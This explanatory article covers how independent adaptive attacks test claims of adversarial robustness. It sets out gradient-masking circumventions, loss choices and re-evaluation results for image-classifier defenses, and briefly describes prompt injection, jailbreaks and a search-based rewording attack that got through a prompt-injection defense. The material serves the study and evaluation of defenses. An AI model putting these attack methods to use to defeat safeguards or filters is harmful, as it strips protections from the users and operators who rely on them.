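# Independent adaptive attacks as a check on robustness claims

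## What a robustness claim says and how an adaptive attack tests it

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as its developers intend when someone tries to make it misbehave. Researchers and companies try to improve it by retraining the model, adding filters around it or giving it extra instructions. They usually then attack their own defense and publish a self-reported result. Outsiders sometimes run a re-evaluation, which is a new test using their own attacks, and the two results can differ greatly. Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads, let through 2% of a fixed list of attacks but 96% of the attacks that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored to it in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

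Both numbers can be right, but the 2% applies only to one list. The 96% is much closer to what a company would want to know before letting such a model read its customers' email.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Much of the method comes from work on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "adversarial example" broadly, for any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. Most papers on defenses use it only for a picture that the classifier got right until an attacker changed it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Gilmer and colleagues objected that few real attackers have to be so discreet. For example, someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter can crop the picture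 or film a television screen, because the audience will put up with it.

Researchers have kept the small-change version largely because they can state it exactly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call it highly limited in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

Attacks on language models differ mainly in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do what its developer has forbidden, such as giving instructions for something dangerous. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the model reads on the user's behalf, and the model then harms the user by leaking private data, deleting files or sending messages nobody asked for. Testers of language models mostly report the attack success rate, the share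 of attempted goals that an attack achieves, where lower is better for the defender. Testers of classifiers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the classifier still gets right under attack, where higher is better.

### The threat model

Every robustness claim rests on a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge, resources and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues insist on stating one because a claim without it is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's weights. A threat model also protects the defender from being judged by attacks outside the claim. If a paper claims robustness to changes of a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack that exceeds that size or uses another measure may be informative, but it does not refute the claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a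 False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore tested each defense only under the threat model stated in its paper, although exceeding those limits would often have been easy.

An attacker may want any wrong label or only one particular error. A malware author, for example, benefits when a scanner labels a malicious program as harmless, but not when it makes the opposite mistake.

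An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see what the model returns. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the model's numerical scores for each possible output and those who see only the finished text or label.

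Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker a great deal of computing power. They do not count a defense as secure, in the sense that encryption is secure, if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. They openly accept that their results therefore show that a defense can be broken, but show little about how much effort breaking it takes. That effort may matter just as much to an operator worried about casual misuse.

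### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack set is a list of attacks collected earlier and reused unchanged. It takes little effort to run and allows comparison between defenses. Its weakness is that the attacker moves first. Gilmer and colleagues, who describe attack and defense as a game, point out that this order gives the defender a large advantage. Any fixed procedure for making attacks produces inputs of a recognizable sort, so the defender can collect samples and train a model to handle them, but the next attacker can use a different procedure. In an adaptive attack, the defender moves first, and the attacker studies the final defense before designing or tuning an attack against it.

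For image classifiers the usual starting point is projected gradient descent. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient at the original picture. The attack shifts the picture a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step overshoots the permitted amount of change, the attack moves the picture back to the nearest permitted one, and then it repeats the whole cycle, often hundreds of times. In symbols, each step is

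$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ the step size and $P$ the operation that pulls the picture back inside the limit.

Adapting such an attack means choosing a loss that suits the defense, deciding which of the defense's components to target, and averaging over any randomness it adds. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated the thirteen defenses they studied by combining known techniques differently for each one. They concluded that adapting attacks cannot be fully automated.

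Text is harder to search than images, because words can't be changed gradually as pixel values can, and a small change of wording can alter a model's behavior unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues therefore mostly had their programs work on the text itself. In their search-based attack, a language model proposes rewordings, the program scores each one by how the defended model responds, and the next round builds on the better ones. The attack thus uses feedback from the defense under test, which a static list does not.

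### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Take test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a classifier $f$. For each input, let $S(x_i)$ be the set of altered versions that the threat model allows, for instance every picture in which no pixel has moved by more than some amount $\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy is then

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right].$$

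The bracket equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. With the minimum, an input scores 1 only if the classifier is right on every allowed version of it. The sum then averages these scores over the test set.

An adaptive attack searches for failures, whereas random testing tries random changes and counts errors, so it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. Typical and worst-case performance can also differ widely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the best of 107 submitted defenses classified more than 90% of all the attackers' images correctly, but no defense had a worst-case score above 53.6%.

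Nobody can compute $R$ by checking every case. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 color values. If each may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps in either direction, one picture has up to about $10^{3780}$ allowed versions. An attack $a$ examines a tiny fraction of them and hands back one candidate, $a(x_i)$. Since a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any single member of it,

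$$R \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\right].$$

The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better attack can lower the bound, but never below the true value. If a defense is claimed to have a robust accuracy of 62% and an attack within its threat model leaves only 40% of the same test inputs correct, the claim is false, however many other attacks failed. If the attack leaves 62% correct, the true figure could still be anywhere from zero to 62%. Athalye and colleagues describe this asymmetry in terms of labor, since an attacker has to find only one way through while the defender has to show that none exists.

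A failed attack can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 81.30% of unaltered images right. Under one of their gradient attacks, it still got 79.67% right, which looks like near-immunity. Under another, which differed mainly in its loss, it got 41.16% right. The classifier's internal scores were so extreme that the computer rounded most of the gradient under the usual loss to zero, leaving the first attack almost nothing to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, made an ordinary gradient attack far more effective.

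Combining attacks raises a smaller point of arithmetic that makes a large difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that two attacks run on the same 100 images. Attack A leaves 60 correct and attack B leaves 58. It is tempting to report 58%, the result of the stronger attack. But the two may fool different images:

| Number of images | Under attack A | Under attack B | Correct in the worse case |
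|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | right | right | yes |
| 19 | right | wrong | no |
| 17 | wrong | right | no |
| 23 | wrong | wrong | no |

An attacker who can try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works fools 59 images, so 41% is the tightest bound these two attacks support. This figure can't be calculated from the two totals alone. When 60 images survive A and 58 survive B, the number that survive both could be anything from 18, if the attacks fool none of the same images, to 58, if B fools every image that A does.

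Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an extreme example. If each of $n$ attacks fools only one of $n$ images, and each fools a different one, then every attack has an error rate of $1/n$, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each image always succeeds. Real cases are less extreme. Against one randomized classifier, Croce and Hein's two gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 48.81% and 49.37%. Choosing the best attack for each image from these two and a much weaker third reduced it to 45.56%. The originally reported accuracy was 51.48%.

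For language models, a measured attack success rate is instead a lower bound on the rate the best attacker within the threat model could achieve, apart from the chance error of a small sample and the effect of repeated attempts. The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. Automatic graders are themselves models and can misclassify a harmless answer as a forbidden one, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

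The evidence needed to refute a robustness claim depends on its wording. One picture that fools the model does not refute a claim of 62% robust accuracy, which already allows for failure on 38% of pictures. But a single universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across most forbidden requests in a domain, refutes a developer's claim that none exists. No number of failed attempts proves either claim. As Nasr and colleagues write, the most a defender can get from testing is for a serious attempt to "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

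### Kerckhoffs's principle

Testers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers, and modern cryptography still follows it by making the method public and keeping only the key secret. Carlini and colleagues apply it even when the attacker has black-box access, because they think it unreasonable to expect a design to stay secret. They also see no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know a defense exists.

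Defenders may still keep small secrets if they can easily replace a leaked one and nobody can work it out by querying the system. For example, a defense may keep secret the new random numbers it draws for each input, as long as the attacker knows how it draws them. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

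Testing against an attacker who knows everything is useful because a defense that withstands that attacker also withstands one who knows less, while the reverse does not follow. One objection is that many real attackers do know less. They have no copy of the model, they pay for each query, and the company may close their account if it notices them experimenting. Goodfellow answers that an attacker with a private copy can test attacks on it and send only the one that worked. He concedes that a copy is not always enough, because an attacker who learns the starting input at the last moment may have no time to try many attacks. A white-box break of a closed product is therefore good evidence of a flaw in the defense, but weaker evidence of danger to its users until somebody shows that an outsider could get the same access or succeed without it.

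### Certified guarantees

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a certified guarantee gives a lower bound by proving that, for a stated share of the test inputs, no allowed change makes the classifier wrong. Croce and Hein report that the two bounds nearly meet for one classifier of handwritten digits. With each pixel free to move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a proof guaranteed at least 93.32% and their attacks left 93.96%. The true value lies between the two, so the 96.38% in the classifier's own paper was too high. The guarantee covers only those test digits and that kind of change, not new digits or slightly rotated versions of the same ones. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that such proofs mostly required networks built for the purpose, and that the best unproven defenses often had far higher estimated robustness. In 2020, Croce and Hein still found certified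 methods uncompetitive on CIFAR-10 when large changes were allowed. Both judgments are old and concern image classifiers. Language models pose a more basic problem, because a proof needs an exact description of the permitted inputs and of what counts as failure, and nobody has an exact description of "helping with something forbidden".

### Degrees of independence

Anyone with access to the defense can rerun a successful attack, whatever the attacker's motives. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the teams behind all thirteen defenses and offered their code or adversarial examples; twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one never replied. A failed attack is harder to check because its value depends on the testers' skill and effort, which readers have to take partly on trust. Independence therefore matters most when testers report that a defense held up.

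A developer's own red team, the employees who attack the company's products before others do, has the best access but the least independence. Nasr and colleagues think that the builders of a defense are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. But in 2020, outsiders lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defenses, even though almost all of the teams had run adaptive attacks on their own defense, which suggests that being well placed is not enough. Carlini and colleagues offer a psychological reason, which is that most people who have spent months making something work find it difficult to suddenly want it to fail.

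Paid contractors did not build the defense, but the developer chooses them, sets the scope of their work and may have a say in what they publish. A government institute has no product to sell and no client to please, though it may need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model in any depth. Employees of another AI company have skill and computing power, but they also have a commercial interest in showing that a rival's defense fails. That interest may affect which defenses they choose to attack, although an attack that works is still valid. Academics with competing defenses have no obligations to the developer, but they are likely to have less money and, for a closed product, no more access than any customer.

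These groups overlap in practice. *The Attacker Moves Second* has fourteen authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as university researchers. Six of them worked at Google DeepMind, and one of the twelve defenses they attacked, Model Armor, is a Google product. Another of the fourteen, Chawin Sitawarin, helped create StruQ, which they also attacked. Readers would have had reason to be suspicious if Nasr and colleagues had declared either defense sound, but they reported defeating both.

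## Hand-built attacks on image-classifier defenses since 2017

Much of the evidence on how well published defenses withstand attacks by outsiders comes from image classifiers. The core of it is in three papers from 2017, 2018 and 2020, all co-written by Nicholas Carlini. For each paper, researchers attacked a batch of recent defenses one at a time, by hand. The classifiers are small and old by today's standards, and Tramèr and colleagues, who wrote the 2020 paper, knew of no deployed system that relied on any defense in their batch. The figures are dated, but the mistakes behind them have recurred in later defenses.

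### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label altered pictures correctly had failed, and researchers turned to detecting and rejecting such pictures. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, from the first seven papers to propose them, against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The least informed attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The second knows the type of detector and how it was trained. This attacker trains a copy on other data and attacks the copy, hoping that the same pictures fool the original. The best informed attacker has the detector's weights and attacks the classifier and detector together.

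Carlini and Wagner did not fix a limit on the change and count errors, as later work mostly does. They looked for the smallest change that worked, by minimizing

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'),$$

where the first term is the size of the change, $\ell$ falls as the attack gets closer to success, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. A useful detector is then one that forces the attacker to alter the picture more.

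Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their builders believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. One detector, a second network that reads the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of the pictures made by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. Another detector relied on the border pixels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which are almost always exactly zero and which attacks tended to change. On CIFAR-10, the difference between attacked and ordinary pictures disappeared.

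The fully informed attacker beat all ten detectors. Five did not increase how much the attacker had to change a picture, three increased it slightly, and two increased it substantially only on simple data. For example, a network retrained with an extra class for adversarial pictures caught 98.5% of the uninformed attacker's digits, but the informed attacker succeeded every time with changes only 10% larger than an undefended network required.

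The detector that was hardest to defeat runs the classifier many times, switching off random parts of it, and rejects a picture if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the pictures in the first informed attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to their own loss function and rewrote it so that a picture had to fool several randomly thinned networks at once, which raised the attack's success rate to 98%. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a fairly sound defense. They called this the only detector of the ten that was "not completely broken". On CIFAR-10 the attacker now needed five times as much change to the picture, though a person still could not see it.

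Some of these results are weaker evidence than others. Carlini and Wagner asked for code but could not get it for seven of the ten detectors, so they had to rebuild those seven and may have built some of them badly. They also tested several detectors on data for which the builders had made no claims, so failures there don't contradict any claim. The informed attacker's successes on the builders' own data are stronger evidence.

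### Gradient masking and the ICLR 2018 defenses

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses in all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses appeared robust because of gradient masking. A defense masks gradients when it leaves gradient attacks with no useful direction to follow, even though images that fool the classifier still exist within the permitted limit on changes to the image.

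Many of the nine put a processing step $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, so that the defended system computes $f(g(x))$. To learn which way to shift each pixel, the attacker's program works backward through the system and multiplies the slopes of its parts:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla f\big(g(x)\big),$$

where $J_g$ holds the slopes of the processing step. If those slopes are useless, so is the product, however fragile $f$ may be. Projected gradient descent then wanders or stands still, and the builders read its failure as robustness. Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which this happens and developed an answer to each.

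Shattered gradients occur when some step has no slope or a wrong one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10. Pixels of 128 and 129 both become 130, so the slope is zero and the attack does not move. Yet an attacker who may shift the pixel by 8 can take it to 136, which rounds to 140. The answer is to run the real defense when computing its output, but to put a smooth substitute in place of the rounding when computing the gradient. Because rounding barely alters a picture, the substitute can be the function that leaves the picture unchanged, whose slope is 1:

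$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps, but it still works. Athalye and colleagues call the method backward pass differentiable approximation. The substitution has to be limited to the backward pass. When they also used it to compute the output, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another.

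Stochastic gradients come from randomness. If a defense randomly resizes each picture, a step computed for one draw may be no help against the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many draws $t_i$ of the random transformation:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

One defense of this kind was published with the claim that an attack over a larger set of random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when they counted an image as fooling the classifier only if it did so ten times out of ten. Ten random draws per step were enough to defeat another defense, which randomly switches off neurons and had originally been tested with a single gradient step.

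Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense repeats a computation many times, for example to search for the most natural-looking picture near the one it received. The backward pass multiplies a long chain of slopes. Fifty slopes of 0.5 multiply to less than $10^{-15}$, while slopes above 1 can multiply to a huge number. An attacker can avoid the loop by re-parameterization, which means writing the picture as $x = h(z)$ and searching over $z$ instead of over pixels. The function $h$ produces only pictures that the defense's computation $g$ leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$.

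Re-parameterization had less success than the other remedies. Defense-GAN replaces each picture with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found pictures among the generator's own outputs that fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defense would have left these pictures unchanged, but the real version searches imprecisely, and its errors happened to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used approximate gradients and succeeded on 45% of the digits, so they count Defense-GAN as only partly circumvented. Approximate gradients also defeated PixelDefend, which works on a similar idea. Re-parameterization alone therefore defeated none of the nine defenses as published.

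Two of the nine defenses did not mask gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below the claimed level. One was adversarial training as developed by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and the other was a variant of it. The table lists the robust accuracy that the builders reported and the re-measured figure where the two are comparable.

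| Defense | Data | Builders' figure | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (color values as rows of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (compressing or rebuilding the picture) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
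| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (smaller changes allowed) | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The robustness figures that builders reported for their own defenses would have been a poor guide to which defenses were sound. By those figures, thermometer encoding with adversarial training was the best of the CIFAR-10 entries, and cascade adversarial training, whose builders had attacked it properly, was the worst.

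### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Builders responded to these results by testing their defenses more seriously. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses whose builders tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses to find out whether better testing had produced better defenses. Each had passed peer review at one of three leading machine-learning conferences. They picked defenses that illustrated different ideas, and took only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way. All thirteen claimed white-box robustness, and all but one, a detector for speech recognition, dealt with images.

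"Nearly all" is a little generous for this batch, since Tramèr and colleagues found no analysis of adaptive attacks in three of the thirteen papers. But the other defenses did not fare noticeably better. These are the CIFAR-10 results for which the paper gives clear figures before and after:

| Defense | Builders' robust accuracy | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
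| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (smaller changes allowed) | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, integrated version | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

Not all of these defenses fell to zero accuracy under attack, but the accuracy that remained was not always due to the defense. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it, kept 43.9%. The underlying model kept 42.5% without the blending, so the defense added almost nothing.

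In several cases, the builders of a defense used a suitable attack but stopped it too early. Ensemble diversity combines several networks trained to disagree about the wrong answers. Its builders ran projected gradient descent for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size in the same kind of attack, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. They then added an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, and after a few repetitions accuracy fell to zero.

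Programming was another source of error. The code for the error-correcting defense applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms that the computer could not evaluate accurately, and the attack only had to bypass them. k-Winners-Take-All, by contrast, deliberately destroys gradients by making the network's output jump when the input changes slightly. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a usable direction by averaging across 20,000 random variations of the picture at each of 100 steps, which is a lot of computation for one picture.

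### One defense from first reading to final figure

Tramèr and colleagues expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive their attack. In the integrated version of this defense, an ordinary classifier first assigns a picture to one of the ten classes. A detector trained for that class then scores the picture, and the system rejects it if the score is too low. The builders seemed to have done everything right. They trained the detectors on adversarial pictures, tested them separately and wrote an adaptive attack on the whole system.

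Tramèr and colleagues read the paper for reasons why it might still fail. The design was simple and nothing in it suggested gradient masking. What they found was a flaw in the builders' loss function. Let $y$ be the correct class, $z_i$ the classifier's score for class $i$ and $h_i$ the score of that class's detector. Once the classifier had made a mistake, the builders' attack tried to raise

$$\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x'),$$

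the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But the system consults only one detector, the one for the class that the classifier now predicts. If the attack has made the classifier call a cat a dog, raising the truck detector's score achieves nothing and uses up part of the permitted change.

The obvious correction is to raise the score of whichever detector belongs to the current prediction. Tramèr and colleagues considered this and disliked it, because the prediction may switch from dog to truck halfway through and waste the work done on the dog detector. They decided to fix a target class $t$ in advance. The attack first increases the classifier's lead for that class,

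$$L_t(x') = z_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x'),$$

until the lead exceeds a small margin, and from then on increases $h_t(x')$. They ran it for 100 steps toward each of the nine wrong classes, or 900 steps per picture, and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A similar attack took the generative version, which classifies with the detectors alone, from 55% to 37%.

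They also had to decide when to stop, since the accuracy that remains after an attack is only an upper bound on the defense's true robust accuracy. Doubling the steps and restarting from ten random points lowered accuracy by about one more percentage point. This small gain, along with the simplicity of both the defense and the attack, persuaded them that they were near the true value, though they said they could not prove it. The whole difference between 30% and 11% came from making the attack optimize for the attacker's goal.

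### Why adversarial training held up

Mądry and colleagues treat training and attack as one problem. They look for network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training on the pictures that the attack produces, with their correct labels. In practice the program runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each batch of pictures, trains on the results, and repeats this as the network changes. The network therefore faces an attack tuned to its latest weights throughout training.

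The trained network's robustness depends on the quality of that inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single large gradient step instead, the network learned to handle the narrow range of pictures that such a step produces but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. They also checked whether the stronger attack gets close to the maximum possible loss. For a handful of pictures, they started it from 100,000 random points and found that nearly all runs ended at similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though a rare point with much higher loss could still exist.

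Adversarial training also adds nothing to the network that would block a gradient. Attacks on it run normally and often succeed, which is why the measured figure was reliable. Athalye and colleagues noted that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for masking that Athalye's group recommended.

This training gives real but modest robustness. The CIFAR-10 network got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right, against 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. When attackers had its weights and could change each color value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, it got 45.8% right. It got 64.2% right when they had to work from an independently trained copy. On the much easier MNIST digits, a network trained this way got 89.3% right against attackers who had its weights. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory. The robustness also applies mainly to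 the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues cited evidence that protection is limited under other measures of distance, and noted that, as of 2018, it was difficult to train this way on a collection as large as ImageNet.

Many defenses add a new mechanism to adversarial training, but several have proved less robust than adversarial training alone. Under attack, thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, well below adversarial training alone. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 32%, compared with over 40% for the same network with plain adversarial training. k-Winners-Take-All fell to nearly zero. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues both explain that the added mechanism weakens the attack used during training, which leaves the network unprepared for stronger attacks.

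### Breaks of single defenses since 2023

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, attacked a defense from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. AI-Guardian covers part of each picture with a secret pattern and shuffles the class labels in a secret order. Under its threat model, the attacker has the underlying network but not the secrets, and can query the defended system for its numerical scores. Its builders argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to learn the secrets. Carlini worked them out from the network and the answers to queries, fewer than 800 per model on MNIST, so they failed Kerckhoffs's test for a permissible secret. He then ran an ordinary gradient attack.

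Carlini reports that robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% is presumably the share of pictures on which the attack missed the wrong label it was aiming for, since it hit that label 92% of the time on the builders' released models. The accuracy of those models fell to zero. The builders acknowledged the break. Carlini devised the attack, and GPT-4, a language model released that year, wrote all the code to his instructions.

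In 2024, the same conference accepted a defense called Sabre. Carlini found that its apparent robustness came from a bug in the original evaluation code, and that correcting one line removed it. That year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr also re-evaluated "Ensemble everything everywhere", which combines a network's internal layers with several noisy versions of the picture at different resolutions. They found that the randomness and the way of combining the layers masked the gradients. Standard techniques then removed nearly all of the defense's claimed robustness.

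New defenses were still failing because of gradient masking six years after Athalye and colleagues described it and published working code against it. Tramèr and colleagues had blamed how builders tested their defenses, not a lack of technique. Carlini wrote in 2023 that breaking a published defense typically takes a few hours. The automated attack suite AutoAttack has existed since 2020, but it only partly defeated two defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely by hand.

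### Whether the attackers chose weak targets

Attackers who choose their own targets may succeed often only because they choose weak defenses. This is a serious problem for the single-defense breaks. Carlini says he chose AI-Guardian partly because it was "obviously insecure". Its builders had claimed, for instance, that an attacker who replaced the central 90% of a picture would succeed less than 15% of the time. Such cases show that a leading conference can accept a defense that doesn't work, but not how common such defenses are.

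The objection is much weaker against the three large re-evaluations. Carlini and Wagner evaluated the first seven detection papers to appear. Athalye and colleagues evaluated every paper at one conference that met a stated condition, and reported the two defenses whose robustness they could not reduce. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses by judgment, but they published the results for every one and state that they left none out because of how the attack went. The defenses in the 2018 and 2020 batches had all passed peer review, so they were probably better than the average proposal.

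The choice of papers leaves some bias in these results. One of the nine papers from 2018 proposed a way to study adversarial images, which its authors did not intend as a defense. Of the other eight, Athalye and colleagues fully defeated five and partly defeated a sixth. They also left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, so their results apply only to unproven white-box claims. The attackers had sympathies too. Aleksander Mądry, whose own method had survived in 2018, co-wrote the 2020 paper with three others. Since most of the builders confirmed the attacks, these sympathies could have affected only the choice of targets.

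The 2020 selection has a less obvious bias. Tramèr and colleagues chose one defense per idea, which favored new mechanisms, and these are likely to be more fragile than small refinements of a method that already works. Their attacks defeated all thirteen defenses. This is strong evidence against trusting a new mechanism just because its builders say it is robust, but it probably overstates how likely a careful variant of adversarial training is to fail.

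## Standard attack suites and automated attackers

Breaking defenses by hand takes experts, and far more defenses appear each year than experts can examine. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a program that runs the same four attacks on any image classifier, with nothing for the tester to tune. It exposed many false claims with little effort but missed others because it does not adapt to unfamiliar defenses. Researchers have since tried to automate the adaptation too, most recently with AI agents, which are language models that write and run code to carry out a task.

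### How AutoAttack works

In ordinary projected gradient descent, the tester chooses the step size and the loss, and a bad choice of either can make a fragile classifier look robust. AutoAttack's version adjusts the step size during the attack, starting with steps twice as large as the permitted change so that it can explore widely. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or the search has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best picture found so far.

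AutoAttack runs this search with two losses. One is cross-entropy, the usual choice, which extreme scores can disable. To avoid that problem, Croce and Hein based the other on a ratio of scores:

$$L = \frac{s_w - s_c}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}.$$

Here $s_c$ is the score for the correct class, $s_w$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The loss turns positive once a wrong class has the highest score. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss unchanged because the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally, so extreme scores no longer weaken the attack. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

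The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses the classifier's scores but no gradients. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random trials per picture. A picture counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks.

This variety matters because each attack sometimes fails badly. One CIFAR-10 network still classified 89.48% of images correctly under the cross-entropy search but none under the search with the ratio loss. FAB left another network's accuracy at its full 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%.

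### Claimed and re-measured accuracy in 2020

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. For the 49 models without randomness, the re-measured robust accuracy compares with the builders' figures as follows:

| Drop from the builders' figure | Models |
|---|---|
| None (the new figure was 0.03 points higher) | 1 |
| Up to 10 points | 35 |
| 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| More than 30 points | 8 |

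The median drop in robust accuracy was about 4 points. Most builders had therefore tested their defenses reasonably well, but about a quarter had overstated robustness by more than 10 points. Defenses that use randomness did worse. AutoAttack lowered their robust accuracy in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

Many of the large errors seem to come from the choice of loss. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at the usual limit of 8 steps per color value, the highest claimed accuracy under attack was 68.7%, for a network trained with adversarial interpolation training, a variant of adversarial training. AutoAttack's cross-entropy search left 71.40% of images correctly classified, close to the claim, but the ratio loss left 37.54% and the full suite 36.45%. The plain adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% under the full suite.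 In four other cases where accuracy fell more than 20 points below the claim, the claim was also within 4 points of the cross-entropy result.

The sample leans toward cooperative teams. Croce and Hein used models that the builders had published or sent to them, or that they could retrain from released code. Several teams did not reply or had nothing to share. On average, the attacks used about as much computation as the builders' own tests, so the builders did not miss the errors for lack of computation.

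### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Developers submit their networks, and the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. If someone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the leaderboard also lists that result in a column for the best known robust accuracy.

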